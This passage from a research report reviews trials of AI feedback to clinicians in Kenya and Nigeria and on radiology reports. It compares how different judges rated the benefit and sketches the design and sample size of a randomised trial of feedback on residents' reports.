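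Individual patients may have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says. But such cases could be too rare to change the failure rate noticeably among 9,000 patients.

### Feedback judged by someone who has seen the patient

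The study by Abaluck and colleagues shows most clearly that approval of feedback may not match its benefit. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after receiving a model's feedback. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient, then compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

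| Who judged | What they had seen | Effect of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | The patient and the feedback | Better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Notes and test results | Plans with an error fell by 15.8 points |
| Clinic physicians, same 59 patients | The patient, notes and test results | Fell by 3.6 points (within chance) |
| Clinic physicians, 450 patients | The patient, notes and test results | Fell by 0.9 points (within chance) |

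The clinic physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so many could have been improved. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the feedback. But the model's advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the clinic physician's decisions as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. The feedback led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

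Either the academic physicians or the clinic physicians may have been right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the clinic physicians had met the patients and may have known better which treatments would work for them.

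The New York readers saw the radiology reports without the images, which put them in the same position as the academics. They could judge whether GPT-4o's feedback fitted the text, but not whether following it would have made the report more accurate. A reader would have to open the scan to be in the same position as the clinic physicians.

### A trial of feedback on residents' reports

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of whether such feedback makes residents write better reports. Verdone and colleagues leave one to future work. A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because residents improve during training anyway.

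A trial could randomly assign residents to receive weekly feedback from the model or only the usual corrections from attendings. The main outcome should be the error rate in new drafts before the model comments on them. Otherwise the trial would measure how well residents follow instructions rather than what they have learned. It could also continue for some months after the feedback stops to see whether any improvement lasts.

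The model that gives the feedback should not also judge whether it helps. In the 2025 Penda study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and did not fall among those who could not. This suggests that the officers who saw the alerts learned from the tool, but they may partly have learned to write notes that GPT-4o would not flag. In a trial with residents, attendings should look for errors in the drafts without knowing which group each draft comes from, and should check at least a sample of drafts against the images. They should also count new mistakes that residents could have picked up from wrong explanations.

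Such a trial would probably need several hospitals. If 15% of drafts have a BI-RADS category that does not fit the description, and the feedback lowers this to 10%, the trial would need about 680 independent drafts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But drafts by the same resident resemble one another. If that correlation is a modest 0.02 and each resident writes 50 drafts, each group would need about 1,350 drafts, or 27 residents.
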